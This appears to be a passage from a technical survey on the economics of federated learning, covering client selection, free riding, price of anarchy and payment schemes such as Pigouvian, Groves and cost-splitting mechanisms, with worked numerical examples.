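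Li and colleagues suggest that partial participation strikes a balance, with enough data-rich clients to improve the model and not so many that mismatch spoils it. Their own formula implies something more drastic, which neither version of the paper points out. Define

x_i = σ² − dγ²/D_i

which is positive exactly when a type is above the threshold. A little algebra turns the error formula into

ε = σ² − Σ K_i x_i / K²

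Suppose a group of two or more participants includes at least one client with a positive x, and let x_m be the largest x in the group. The sum Σ K_i x_i is at most K · x_m, so the group's error is at least σ² − x_m/K. If client m trained alone, the error would be σ² − x_m, which is lower. The other participants make the model worse and add their costs, so removing them all raises welfare. This holds for any value curve on which a lower error is never worth less. It also holds with an error limit, since client m's solo model meets any limit that the group's model meets.

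So if any x_i is positive and training is worthwhile, the optimum has exactly one participant, provided that data-rich clients are not too expensive. The only alternative is a group of only clients at or below the threshold, whose error can't get below σ² but which might be cheap. Suppose σ² = 1 and dγ² = 100, so that the threshold is 100 examples. Ten clients have 50 examples and a cost of 1 each, and an eleventh has 125 examples and a cost of 300. The ten small clients together reach an error of 1.1, and the large one alone reaches 0.8. If those models are worth 40 and 60 to each of the eleven clients, the net value is 440 − 10 = 430 with the small group and 660 − 300 = 360 with the large client. Proposition 1 would exclude the small clients here, so it also needs a condition on costs.

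The result implies that when clients differ a lot and one of them has plenty of data, the best form of federated learning is for that client to train alone and give the others copies of the model. This looks absurd as advice, and it happens because the welfare function assigns every client the participants' error, including clients that only use the model.

With the outsiders' own mismatch term, ((K + 1)/K) · σ², the answer changes. For 20 clients of one type, with σ² = 1 and an error of 0.8 for each when training alone, the two kinds of error compare as follows:

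| Participants | Error for participants | Error for the others | Average over all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |

In the table, the participants' error is lowest with one participant, but the average error over everyone who uses the model is highest there and lowest with full participation. Costs would reduce the best number of participants again, but there is no longer any reason to expect it to be one. When clients differ strongly, a welfare calculation therefore has to use separate errors for participants and for everyone else, and Proposition 1 would have to be proved again with those separate errors.

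Li and colleagues' experiments with dissimilar clients don't settle the question, because they tested each model on the same 10,000 images. The error measured this way is closer to the error for outsiders than to the error in the formula.

### Searching by type

A server that knows all the costs and the value curve can try every possible group of participants if there are few enough. Twenty clients can form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 groups. If they fall into three types of 10, 5 and 5 clients, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, only the number from each type matters, which leaves 11 · 6 · 6 = 396 combinations. A laptop can check those in an instant, without any assumption about the shape of the welfare function.

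| Method | Combinations to evaluate | Finds the optimum if |
|---|---|---|
| Every group of clients | 1,048,576 | always |
| Every combination of counts | 396 | clients of one type are interchangeable |
| Each type fully in or out | 8 | welfare is convex in the counts |
| Adding one client at a time | 60 at most | welfare is concave in a strong sense |

Counting by type loses its advantage as the number of types grows. Eight types of ten clients already make 214 million combinations, and if every client is its own type, the search must again cover every possible group of clients. In wireless networks, the choice of clients also interacts with other decisions. *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2025) chooses the clients, their bandwidth and their number of training steps together to maximise welfare. It attributes the difficulty of the problem to the yes-or-no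 variables and their links with the other variables.

### Adding one client at a time

The greedy method starts with no participants and repeatedly adds the client that increases welfare most, until no addition increases it. The method is fast, but whether the result is optimal depends on the welfare function.

It is optimal if welfare is separable and concave, meaning that welfare is a sum of terms, one for each type, and each added client of a type contributes no more than the one before. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026), a paper on dividing up a budget for AI reasoning, gives a short proof for a fixed total and credits the result to Fox. Suppose a server has room for a set number of participants. If the next client of one type would add more than the last client of another type did, swapping them would increase welfare, so the allocation isn't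 optimal. At an optimum there is therefore some number λ that is no larger than the gain from any type's last client and no smaller than the gain from any type's next one. With concave terms, any allocation that passes this test is optimal. λ is in effect the gain a client must bring to justify taking a place. If places are unlimited, λ is zero, which gives the first-difference condition for each type.

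Greedy allocation also works under more complicated limits. *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part II* (2018) summarises a 1986 theorem by Federgruen and Groenevelt showing that it is exact for a large family of constraints, such as a cap on participants from each country within a cap on the total. *A Survey of Algorithms for Separable Convex Optimization with Linear Ascending Constraints* (2016) notes that the running time grows with the number of units to hand out, and describes a faster version by Hochbaum that hands out many units at a time. The extra speed matters when the participants are millions of phones, but makes little difference for 20 hospitals.

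The value of a shared model is not separable, though, because it depends on all the participants together. Murota's survey covers a wider class of functions, called M♮-concave, for which a simple check still works. If adding, removing or swapping a single client can't improve the total, no other change can. Welfare belongs to this class if all clients' data are equally useful and only their costs differ. The best group then consists of the clients with the lowest costs. If the costs in the ten-client example were 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and upwards, the first five clients would add 300, 100, 50, 30 and 20 to the total benefit. The best group would have four clients, because the fifth would add less than its cost of 30.

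The class also includes values that depend on the number of participants in each of several groups, if any two groups are either separate or one inside the other, such as regions within countries. It doesn't generally include values that depend on groups that partly overlap, such as hospitals grouped by both country and speciality.

Differences in data size alone can make the greedy method miss the best set of clients. Suppose each example gives the clients a combined benefit of 0.2, up to 400 examples, and further examples add nothing. One hospital has 300 examples and a cost of 30. Two others have 200 examples each and a cost of 21 each. The greedy method takes the large hospital first, for a welfare of 60 − 30 = 30. Adding a small hospital lowers this to 80 − 51 = 29, and exchanging the large one for a small one lowers it to 40 − 21 = 19, so the method stops. The two small hospitals together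 would give a welfare of 80 − 42 = 38.

The greedy method has another risk under Li and colleagues' assumptions. Welfare can fall with the first few clients and rise later, so a method that looks one client ahead may stop before welfare starts to rise. Checking the eight corners is better in that case, and checking all 396 combinations is better still, because the result remains correct if the assumption about value fails.

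### Probabilities in place of whole numbers

Another way to avoid whole numbers is to choose each client's probability of taking part. A probability can take any value between zero and one, so calculus applies again. *JSAM* (2026), a scheme for federated learning with privacy guarantees, chooses a selection probability for every client. The best probabilities follow the order of the clients' "virtual costs", which depend on how much they mind losing privacy. The client with the lowest virtual cost has a better than average chance of selection, and some clients may have no chance at all. Once the clients are in order, the server has only two unknowns to find, the threshold client and that client's probability, however many clients there are.

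Letting each client choose at random, once for the whole of training, whether to participate makes the problem easier to solve but doesn't improve the result. Each outcome still has a whole number of participants, so the expected welfare is an average over these outcomes and can't exceed the highest of them. In the ten-client example, the best common probability is about 0.465, which gives 4.65 participants on average and an expected welfare of 366.6, compared with 380 for exactly four. The expected welfare is lower because sometimes too few or too many clients participate.

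Fractional participation is more meaningful when clients decide each round whether to join. A client that joins 39% of the rounds does roughly 39% of the computing, and its data still shape the model. Li and colleagues consider only clients that join for all of training, but say that joining some rounds at random would lead to similar results. The ten-client value curve cannot test this claim because it depends only on how many clients take part, not how often.

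Some schemes let clients choose a level of participation, then convert the levels into yes-or-no decisions about who participates. In *DisC* (2026), a scheme for wireless networks, each client picks its own level and the base station schedules the clients with the highest levels. The paper proves that at least one Nash equilibrium in levels exists. The number of clients to schedule must still be chosen as a whole number, and the existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee that the scheduled group maximizes welfare.

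## What clients do when nobody pays them

In the ten-client example, only one client trains if nobody pays, although welfare is highest when four do. The first client to train gains 5 on net and a second would lose 15, so one participant is a Nash equilibrium. Welfare is 275 with one participant and 380 with four. The price of anarchy is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, which here is 380/275 = 1.38.

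The game has ten equilibria in which only one client trains, one for each client, so it doesn't determine which client that will be. The client that trains gets a payoff of 5, while the other nine get the same model without training and have a payoff of 30 each, so every client would rather someone else did the training.

If the clients can't agree who goes first, each may decide at random whether to train. In another equilibrium, each of the ten trains with a probability of about 3%, at which training raises the model's value to the client by exactly 25 on average. The chance that nobody trains is then 73%, and expected welfare is about 76, compared with 366.6 at the best common probability. The price of anarchy of 1.38 excludes equilibria in which clients choose at random, and including this one raises it to 5.

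### How the loss changes with cost and numbers

The unpaid outcome depends heavily on the cost of training:

| Cost of training | Clients that train unpaid | Best number | Unpaid welfare | Best welfare | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 540.5 | 540.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | 438 | 505.5 | 1.15 |
| 12 | 1 | 6 | 288 | 442.3 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 1 | 4 | 275 | 380 | 1.38 |
| 31 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 357 | unlimited |

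At a cost of 0.5, all ten clients train without payment, because even the tenth client to join raises the model's value to itself by 0.55. Phones are probably close to this case, since their owners hardly notice the training. At a cost of 31, no client gains from training alone, so none starts, although three participants would produce a welfare of 357.

Adding more clients widens the gap. With 100 clients and a training cost of 25, still only one client trains, because the value of the model to a client doesn't depend on how many others use it. The socially optimal number rises to 14 or 15, and the ratio to 1.76. The ratio approaches 2 as the group grows but stays below it, because the first participant already produces a model worth half as much as a perfect one.

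### A shared model as a public good

A good is public if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it, as with street lighting. Paul Samuelson gave the theory of public goods its usual form in 1954 (Pickhardt, 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*). His rule for the best supply is the marginal condition N · v′(K) = c. If people benefit differently, the left side is the sum of their marginal benefits. Clients that count only their own benefit therefore supply too little.

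Samuelson concluded that no decentralised price system could reach the best supply. He reasoned that each person gains by giving "false signals", pretending to want the good less than they do (quoted in the essay *Paul Samuelson*, 2017). A server that charged clients according to what they said the model was worth to them would run into the same problem.

A trained model meets the first half of the definition, because another copy costs nothing. The server's rules determine whether it meets the second half, that nobody is excluded. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, assume that nobody is, as the ten-client example does. Alkarmi and colleagues assume instead that a client that stays out gets nothing from the others' data. A later section examines how a server can discourage free riding by withholding the model.

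### Fifty nodes that choose how often to train

Buratto and colleagues, who measured how training time depends on participation, also calculated what their 50 nodes would choose for themselves. The nodes train ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 11 million parameters, on equal random shares of CIFAR-10. Before training starts, each node fixes the probability p with which it will join any given round. Its payoff is

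u = −E[D] − c · p − γ · ln(1/p − 1/2)

Here E[D] is the expected number of rounds until the model reaches 73% accuracy, and c is the node's cost of taking part, measured in rounds. The last term is a reward, initially removed by setting γ to zero.

When participation costs nothing, the best common participation probability is about 0.61, but the reported equilibrium is 0.24. The price of anarchy, defined as the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest cost a central planner could achieve, is about 1.28. This ratio is consistent with the measurements. Training took an average of 45.5 and 51 rounds at the probabilities tested on either side of 0.24, and 37.75 rounds at 0.61.

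A ratio of costs isn't comparable with a ratio of welfare. If cost in the ten-client example means what the participants spend plus each client's shortfall from a perfect model worth 60, the same two outcomes cost 325 and 220. The cost ratio is then 1.48, while the welfare ratio is 1.38.

At zero cost, the payoff function of Buratto and colleagues doesn't fit their description of the result as a tragedy of the commons, in which selfish users neglect a shared resource. When c and γ are both zero, every node's payoff is −E[D], so all 50 nodes want the same thing. At the best common probability, a small change by all the nodes together would neither shorten nor lengthen the training, so one node can't gain by changing alone. The optimum is therefore also an equilibrium. A probability of 0.24 could be a second equilibrium only if the curve fitted to the measurements is also flat there. The nodes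 would then be stuck because of poor coordination, not free riding.

Free riding begins once c is above zero. Going from 5 to 25 clients per round saved 34.5 rounds, or about 1.7 per extra client. A node deciding whether to join every round weighs its own cost against those 1.7 rounds, though its joining saves the 50 nodes about 86 rounds in total. Buratto and colleagues find that as the cost rises, the probability that unpaid nodes participate quickly falls to zero and the price of anarchy grows without limit. The direction is plausible, but their measurements start at a probability of 0.1, so they don't cover the complete collapse. The collapse is also odd given their chosen payoff, because if training never finishes without participants, a node that cares only about delay has a strong reason to be the first to join.

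The proposed reward depends on the age of information, the average time since the server last received an update from a node. For a node that joins with probability p, this is 1/p − 1/2 rounds, or 3.7 rounds at p = 0.24 and 1.2 at p = 0.6. With γ set to about 0.6, the equilibrium probability at zero cost rises to about 0.6 and the price of anarchy falls to about 1. Participation still drops as the cost increases, but it never reaches zero, because the logarithm grows without limit as p approaches zero.

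Despite its name, the reward is a charge whenever p is below two thirds, because the average age is then more than one round. Nobody in the model collects the charge or has to fund the reward. The calculation shows that a fairly weak incentive can move the equilibrium, at least when nodes have little reason to limit their participation, but not how a server would implement it.

The energy figures also depend on the hardware. A node that sits out a ten-second round still draws 97 watts while it waits, so finishing sooner saves energy even if more nodes have to work. The trade-off would be different for phones that go back to sleep when they sit out a round.

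### Only the cheapest client collects data

When clients choose how much data to collect, a single client can again end up doing all the work, as in the ten-client example. Karimireddy and colleagues let each client collect as many examples as it likes at a constant cost per example, with all examples equally useful to everyone. They prove in Theorem 3.4 that if every client receives the model trained on all the data, only the client with the lowest cost collects any, and it collects exactly as much as it would have alone.

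The client with the lowest cost per example stops adding data when one more example would raise the model's accuracy by less than the example costs. Every other client has higher costs per example, so it has even less reason to add one at that point.

The accuracy curve used earlier, 0.9 − 2√(81/m), illustrates the size of the loss. Suppose ten clients each value accuracy at one unit, and the cheapest pays 0.000072 per example. Without payment, it collects 2,500 examples, for an accuracy of 54%. The others add nothing, and total welfare is 5.22. Welfare is highest at about 11,600 examples, where accuracy is 73% and welfare is 6.49. The cheapest client should collect all of them, but this would cost it 0.84 for a model worth 0.73 to it, so it would refuse unless someone paid it.

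Karimireddy and colleagues call this catastrophic free riding and write that it eliminates the benefits of sharing data. The amount of data is indeed no larger than before, but the other nine clients still benefit because they get a model with 54% accuracy without contributing any. A client whose cost per example is twice the lowest would get a payoff of 0.22 by working alone, and gets 0.54 by contributing nothing.

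One application is a law that would require self-driving car makers to share their driving data. If each maker then gets everyone's data unconditionally, it can cut back its own driving until it has about as much data as before the law.

With this curve, no client finds a problem worth tackling alone if an example costs more than 1/3,000. (The paper prints the general limit as a³/3k, but its formula for a lone client's payoff gives a³/27k.) Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that such a problem stays unsolved when self-interested clients collaborate, even though ten of them together would find it worth solving at up to ten times that limit.

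This conclusion requires one client to have a strictly lower cost per example than the rest. Suppose instead that all ten clients have a cost of 1/2,000 per example and each collects 69 examples. The model reaches 21% accuracy, and each client is left with 0.179 after its costs. A client that stopped collecting would get 0.176, so none stops. Equal costs therefore allow an equilibrium that solves the problem, although with about a fifth of the optimal amount of data.

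Clients that take part can also hold back by adding noise to their updates to protect their privacy. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Privacy-Aware Client Sampling in Federated Learning*, Yuan and Wang (2024) prove that when clients choose how much noise to add and the server picks participants at random, the price of anarchy, measured as a ratio of welfare, can be arbitrarily large. The ratio stays bounded if the server is more likely to pick clients that add less noise.

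### Clients that need a good enough model

Many organisations want a model that reaches a certain standard and have little use for a better one. *One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) models clients that each need to reach a target while contributing as little as possible. In a stable equilibrium, every client reaches its target, and none could contribute less and still do so.

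The price of stability compares the best equilibrium, rather than the worst, with the optimum. Blum and colleagues prove that it can be at least of order √N for N clients, using a construction in which one central client has data that help everyone. As an illustration with simple numbers, suppose a large hospital and 100 clinics each need one unit of useful data. Each client's own data count in full. The hospital's data count one tenth for each clinic, each clinic's data count one tenth for the hospital, and the clinics' data are useless to each other.

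The solution that takes the least data is for the hospital to contribute 10 units, which gives each clinic exactly what it needs. But the hospital needs only one unit for itself, so it would cut back. The clinics would then have to collect their own data, which would add up to more than the hospital needs, so the hospital would contribute nothing. In the only equilibrium, each clinic contributes one unit, for a total of 100 instead of 10. Better coordination would not help here, unlike in the ten-client example, where the clients have ten equally good equilibria to choose from.

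The loss disappears in some cases. If benefits add up linearly, any two clients' data are equally useful to each other, and all clients have the same target, then an equilibrium in which every client contributes something is also the social optimum, provided no other equilibrium has a smaller total contribution. The proof also requires a technical condition on the table of how useful each client's data are to the others. The loss disappears, for instance, when each client's own data are more useful to it than everyone else's combined. Clients with rather different data therefore have less opportunity to free ride, although they also gain less from federating.

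There may also be no equilibrium if contributions must be whole numbers. Blum and colleagues describe three clients in a circle, each of which takes either one sample or none. A client reaches its target if it or the client before it samples. If only one client samples, another misses its target and starts sampling. If two sample, one of them would reach its target without sampling, so it stops, and the choices never settle. An equilibrium always exists if contributions can vary continuously and small changes have limited effects.

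Blum and colleagues also tested standard federated averaging on images of handwritten characters. Four clients had 1,600 training images each, two with mostly easy images and two with mostly difficult ones. Each client's target was 70% accuracy on its own validation images. When all four used all their images, they all reached the target within ten epochs in all 100 runs. When one randomly chosen client used only a quarter of its images, it still reached the target 94% of the time. No client training alone reached the target with half its images or fewer.

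A client in this test could therefore cut its contribution by three quarters at little risk. A method that gives less work to clients close to their targets lowered the 94% to 45%, which leaves much less room for defection. The experimenters imposed the defections, so the test measures the temptation to defect but not how many organisations would give in to it.

Procaccia and colleagues require a low error with high probability, rather than a low average error, and find similar problems. In their example, Alice and Bob each need to learn the labels of two points. If Alice draws the first point 98% of the time and the second 2% of the time, and Bob the reverse, one labelled example from each covers both points with a probability of 96%. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs about 160 examples to reach the same probability. That is also an equilibrium, since Bob is satisfied and Alice can't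 safely contribute less.

Alice and Bob have a good equilibrium, in which each contributes one example. Procaccia and colleagues construct other cases in which even the best equilibrium costs more than cooperation, by a factor that grows without limit as the clients' permitted error shrinks.

### Clients that choose their partners

Clients have a reason to free ride only if taking part costs them something. *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) leaves out such costs and studies how clients choose groups. Each group trains its own model by ordinary weighted averaging, and each client wants the group that gives it the lowest error. An arrangement is stable if no client would rather work alone or join another group whose members would all accept it. The paper measures how well an arrangement serves society by the average error, weighted by the clients'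 numbers of examples.

They apply the error formula used earlier for the three hospitals to clients A, B and C, which have 1, 8 and 15 examples. The noise has a variance of 10 and the true averages have a variance of 1.

| Groups | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 10 | 1.25 | 0.667 | 1.25 |
| All together | 1.834 | 1.253 | 0.670 | 0.913 |
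| A with B, C alone | 2.691 | 1.136 | 0.667 | 0.907 |
| A with C, B alone | 2.382 | 1.25 | 0.633 | 0.911 |

The average error is lowest when A joins B. But A does better with C, which has more data, and C also benefits. B is then left alone, and its error rises. The only stable arrangement is A with C and B alone, which gives an average error 0.45% above the lowest. The three don't stay together either, because B and C would both do slightly better alone.

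Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the worst stable arrangement never has more than nine times the lowest possible error. In a stable arrangement, no client does worse than it would alone, because it could always leave. They compare a client's error alone with the lowest error it could have in any group, and treat very small clients separately. The ratio in their own example is far below nine.

Every stable arrangement is optimal when each client has at least as many examples as the ratio of the two variances, which is 10 in this example. Clients of equal size no longer gain from sharing above the same threshold.

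These results assume that clients know how much data the others hold. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* examines the case where the quality of each client's data is private. In any equilibrium without random choices, either no client is willing to collaborate or only the one with the worst data is. Clients with better data don't want to train a shared model with clients whose data is worse, and they can't identify those clients in advance.

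### A game in which unpaid choices are best

*Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* describes a game in which the clients' own choices maximise welfare. Each client has the same number of examples and a mean that describes its data. The means are evenly spaced along a line, a distance s apart. A client that trains alone bears a cost e, which stands for the error of its model. If it joins a group of K participants, its cost is

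e/K + |own mean − average mean of the participants|

The result assumes that taking part affects clients only by changing their error, and that clients that stay out don't receive the shared model. The free-riding problem in the ten-client example therefore doesn't arise.

Participants in an equilibrium are always neighbours on the line. In a group of K neighbours, the outermost client is (K − 1)s/2 from the average. It stays as long as

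e/K + (K − 1)s/2 ≤ e

which simplifies to K ≤ 2e/s for any group of two or more. The nearest outsider stays out if K + 1 ≥ 2e/s. The equilibrium number, k\*, is therefore 2e/s rounded down, or everyone if 2e/s exceeds the number of clients. If 2e/s is a whole number, that number and the one below it are both equilibria. As in the ten-client example, the game doesn't determine who takes part, because any k\* neighbours will do. Nobody taking part is always an equilibrium too, which matters for how clients reach a good one.

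To find the optimum, add up everyone's costs. With m clients in total, this gives

(m − K + 1) · e + s(K² − 1)/4 if K is odd

and the same expression with K² in place of K² − 1 if K is even. Theorem 2 states that an arrangement has the highest welfare exactly when it is an equilibrium with participants, provided that k\* is unique and odd.

The proviso matters. The paper's chart uses 25 clients and e = 7.9 (790 divided by 100 examples). The totals below are calculated from its formulas for two spacings and do not appear in the paper.

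| Participants | Total cost, s = 1.8 | Total cost, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 174.2 | 176.0 |
| 7 | 171.7 | 174.1 |
| 8 | 171.0 | 174.2 |
| 9 | 170.3 | 174.3 |
| 10 | 171.4 | 176.4 |

The equilibrium number of participants is 2e/s rounded down, while total cost is lowest at the odd number closest to 2e/s. The two agree when rounding down gives an odd number, and otherwise the equilibrium is one participant short. With a spacing of 2, 2e/s is 7.9 and both numbers are 7. With a spacing of 1.8, 2e/s is 8.78, so the equilibrium has 8 participants, but total cost is lowest with 9.

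The paper describes the assumption as achievable for a wide range of spacings. With 25 clients, some but not all take part at spacings between 0.63 and 7.9, and k\* is odd over only about 38% of that range. When k\* is even, however, the total cost at an equilibrium with participants is at most 1.4% above the minimum, and 0.4% above at a spacing of 1.8.

The near-agreement comes from two external effects that almost cancel. When a client joins at the edge of a group of K, its data lower the others' total cost by e/(K + 1). It also pulls the average towards itself, which raises the others' total distance by s/2 if K is odd and leaves it unchanged if K is even. Near the equilibrium, K + 1 is close to 2e/s, so e/(K + 1) is close to s/2. If K is odd, the newcomer therefore has almost no net effect on the others, and the choice that is best for it is nearly the best for everyone. If K is even,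 only the benefit remains, and a client that ignores it may stay out when it should join.

That balance depends on the even spacing, and the paper leaves open whether the result holds without it. With three unevenly spaced clients, the balance can fail and too many take part. Let e be 9, and suppose two clients have identical data while the third is 7.5 away. If only the first two federate, each has a cost of 4.5 and the third has a cost of 9, for a total of 18. If the third joins, its own cost falls to 8 and the others' costs rise to 5.5 each, for a total of 19. The third client joins because this lowers its own cost by 1, although it raises the others' combined cost by 2.

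## Payments equal to a client's effect on others

A joining fee of 2, equal to the harm the third client did to the other two, would have kept it out. In the ten-client example, too few clients participate. A fourth participant would add 3 to the model's value for each of the other nine clients, and paying it the total, 27, would make it train.

When a client joins, welfare changes by the sum of two parts:

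ΔW = (client's own gain in value − its cost) + external effect

Without a payment, a client considers only the part in brackets. If it receives a payment equal to its external effect, its gain from joining is ΔW, so it joins if that raises welfare and stays out if that lowers it. This argument doesn't rely on derivatives or fractional participation, so it applies when each client must either join fully or stay out.

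Economists call such payments Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou, who argued in the 1920s for taxing activities that harm others and subsidising those that help them. In 1973 Theodore Groves extended the idea to groups in which each member's costs and values are known only to that member.

### One reward for everyone, or a schedule

The simplest scheme gives the same reward to every client that trains. In the ten-client example, a K-th client joins if v(K) − v(K − 1) plus the reward is at least 25.

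| Flat reward | Clients that train | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| below 15 | 1 | 275 |
| 15 to 20 | 2 | 350 |
| 20 to 22 | 3 | 375 |
| 22 to 23 | 4 | 380 |
| 23 to 23.6 | 5 | 375 |
| 24 | 7 | 350 |
| 24.5 or more | 10 | 295.5 |

Any reward strictly between 22 and 23 brings in exactly four clients, while at 22 or 23 one client is indifferent. The continuous formula gives a reward of 22.5. At the fractional optimum of K = 3.90, a small increase in participation is worth 2.5 per unit to each client, so it is worth 22.5 per unit to the other nine combined.

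A flat reward of 27, the fourth client's external effect, leads all ten clients to join and cuts welfare to 295.5. A payment of 27 is right for the fourth client, but the fifth client would also receive 27, and its external effect is only 18. If clients were infinitely small, the last client to join and the first one left out would have the same external effect, so one reward would suit both. With whole clients, the two effects can be far apart, and the workable flat rewards lie somewhere between them.

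With identical clients, a reward of c − c/N, here 25 − 2.5 = 22.5, is in the range. At the optimum, the last client to join added at least c/N to the model's value for each client, and the next would add at most c/N. The reward therefore keeps the last participant in and the next client out.

A schedule avoids the problem by letting the payment fall as more clients train. When K clients train, the server pays each of them 9 · [v(K) − v(K − 1)]:

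| Clients that train, K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to each | 270 | 90 | 45 | 27 | 18 |

With four clients training, each is paid 27. If a fifth joined, the payment would drop to 18, and that client would end up with 2 + 18 − 25 = −5, which equals the change in welfare.

The server pays 108 under the schedule, compared with 88 to 92 for a flat reward that brings in the right number of clients. But with the schedule, the server doesn't need to know the cost of training. Suppose the server believes the cost is 25 and offers a flat 22.5. If the true cost is 26, four participants are still best, but only three join, because the fourth would gain only 3 + 22.5 = 25.5. If the true cost is 24, five join. The schedule brings in the right number whatever the cost of training, since each client compares the payment with its actual cost.

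The schedule can lead to a suboptimal equilibrium when the model's value doesn't show steadily diminishing returns. Each client's gain equals the change in welfare, so the clients stop wherever no single one of them could raise welfare by joining or leaving. This can happen with the three hospitals for which the greedy method failed. The large hospital training alone is an equilibrium with a welfare of 30, although the two small ones together would give 38.

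### Asking clients for their costs

Groves's scheme avoids this problem by letting the server choose the group. Every client reports its cost and how much it values the model, and the server picks the group with the highest reported welfare. Each client then receives the welfare that everyone else reports from that choice, minus an amount that its own report cannot affect. Apart from that amount, a client's total payoff equals the group's welfare, so it does best by reporting truthfully, which lets the server find the true optimum.

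A common choice for the amount subtracted is the highest welfare the others could reach without the client. In the ten-client example, the others get 9 · 48 − 75 = 357 when a given client trains along with three more. Without that client, the server would pick a replacement, and the others would get 9 · 48 − 100 = 332. The client therefore receives the difference, 25. This is less than the 27 it would receive under the schedule, where nobody replaces a client that stays out.

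Suppose a client's true cost is 20. If it reports 20, it trains, receives 25 and gains 5. If it reported 22, it would still gain 5, because the payment depends only on the other clients. If it reported 30, it would not be selected and would gain nothing.

The server pays out 100 and collects nothing. Sharma and Teneketzis (2012), in *Local public good provisioning in networks*, reject such payments for their own problem because the payments don't guarantee budget balance and a client would need unlimited communication to describe an arbitrary value curve. Several auctions in a later section start from Groves's idea and also deal with the budget. The designs below balance payments among the clients.

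### Splitting the cost

Groves's scheme gives each client a full stake in total welfare, which is expensive with ten clients. Giving each client an equal share of welfare would align their interests just as well, and the shares would add up to exactly the total. For identical clients, this only requires splitting the training costs equally. With K participants, every client pays 2.5K and each participant is reimbursed its training cost of 25. A client's payoff is then v(K) − 2.5K, one tenth of W(K), so four participants is best for every client. The fourth client's training adds 3 to the model's value for each client and costs each 2.5, while a fifth client's would add only 2.

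Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentives in Federated Learning*, arrive at this rule from a public-goods scheme that the economist Josef Falkinger and colleagues published in 2000. They pay client i

p_i = β · (own cost − average cost of the other clients)

A client that spends more than the average of the other clients receives a subsidy, and one that spends less pays a tax. The payments always sum to zero. The server calculates β from all clients' costs per example. If these costs are equal, β is 1 − 1/N, or 0.9 in the ten-client example. With four participants, each participant receives 15 and the other six clients pay 10 each, so every client ends up with 38. If the other clients' choices stay fixed, training improves a client's payment by 0.9 · 25 = 22.5, which equals the flat reward.

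Under their Theorem 4.1, when clients choose how many examples to contribute, an equilibrium exists for any β from 0 to 1. At the calculated β, according to the theorem, any equilibrium in which every client contributes has the highest welfare among all arrangements in which every client contributes. This holds for a family of welfare measures, from the plain sum of payoffs to the payoff of the worst-off client.

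The result makes sense when clients have equal costs. Each client then bears the same share of the total cost, so if all of them contribute, the same total amount of data is best for each of them.

The theorem can't be right for the plain sum of the clients' utilities when costs are unequal. In a counterexample with two clients, a training example costs the first client 1 and the second 2, and the second values the model twice as much. The paper's equation gives β = 1/3, so each client bears two thirds of the cost of its own examples. In equilibrium, one more example is worth 2/3 to the first client and 4/3 to the second, or 2 in total. The first client could supply it at a cost of 1, so the equilibrium has too little data.

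The scheme also requires everyone's costs to be public, since a client could otherwise exaggerate its costs to collect a larger subsidy. Murhekar and colleagues defend this assumption with examples such as labelling public images, where the price of the work is well known. The subsidy depends on what a client spends, not on how useful its data are. *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* lists this design among those that ignore data quality.

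Murhekar and colleagues tested the scheme on MNIST with ten clients that had up to 100 images each, at a cost of 0.005 per image. Welfare, the sum of the clients' payoffs, was 4.91 when all of them used all their images, 5.34 when each chose for itself without payments, and 5.46 with payments, a gain of 2.2% over choosing without them. The reported gain on CIFAR-10 is 3.7%, but those results are hard to trust. The paper describes 100 clients, but its welfare figures are consistent with one another only if there were ten, and in that case a model trained on 1,000 images would have needed 96% accuracy.

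### Prices that a client cannot influence

An equal split fails when some clients value the model much more than others, because those who value it less will want less training than is best for the group. Each client then needs its own price, and the server has to find these prices even though it can't trust what clients say about themselves.

Tang and Wong (2021), in *An Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, designed such a scheme for organisations that train a model together and all use it. The organisations are arranged in a fixed circle, and each tells the server how many training rounds it wants and names a price per round. The server runs the average number of rounds requested. For each round, an organisation receives the price named by the next organisation in the circle minus the price named by the one after that, and it pays if the result is negative. Each price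 is added once and subtracted once, so the payments sum to zero. There must be at least three organisations, because with two, the price subtracted would be the organisation's own.

Suppose three organisations prefer 10, 20 and 60 rounds, and each one's loss in dollars is half the square of the gap between its preferred number and the actual number. Their combined loss is smallest at 30 rounds. If they name prices of 0, 30 and 10, in that order, the first receives 30 − 10 = 20 dollars per round, the second receives 10, and the third pays 30, so all three want 30 rounds.

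The same holds in general. An organisation can move the average to any number by changing its own request, so the requests settle only when no organisation wants a different number of rounds at the price it faces. Each organisation's price then offsets the difference between its marginal benefit and its marginal cost. The prices sum to zero, so total marginal benefit equals total marginal cost, which is the condition for the highest welfare.

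However, an organisation's price message doesn't affect its own payoff, so it has no reason to name one price over another. To set the prices, Tang and Wong propose an algorithm in which the organisations repeatedly adjust their messages by a set rule, without revealing their values or costs. The algorithm converges to the equilibrium if everyone follows the rule, but the proof doesn't show that a self-interested organisation would follow it. In simulations with MNIST, the algorithm needed about a third fewer iterations than a standard method with 10 organisations and 88% fewer with 20. Organisations that valued the model highly paid those that valued it less.

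The scheme's individual rationality guarantee is weak. Tang and Wong prove that no organisation does worse than it would if there were no training and nobody had a model. But they also assume that nobody can stop an organisation from using the finished model, so the relevant alternative is to leave the scheme and use the model for free. In the ten-client example, a client that pays its share of 10 gets 38, while one that avoids the charge gets 48.

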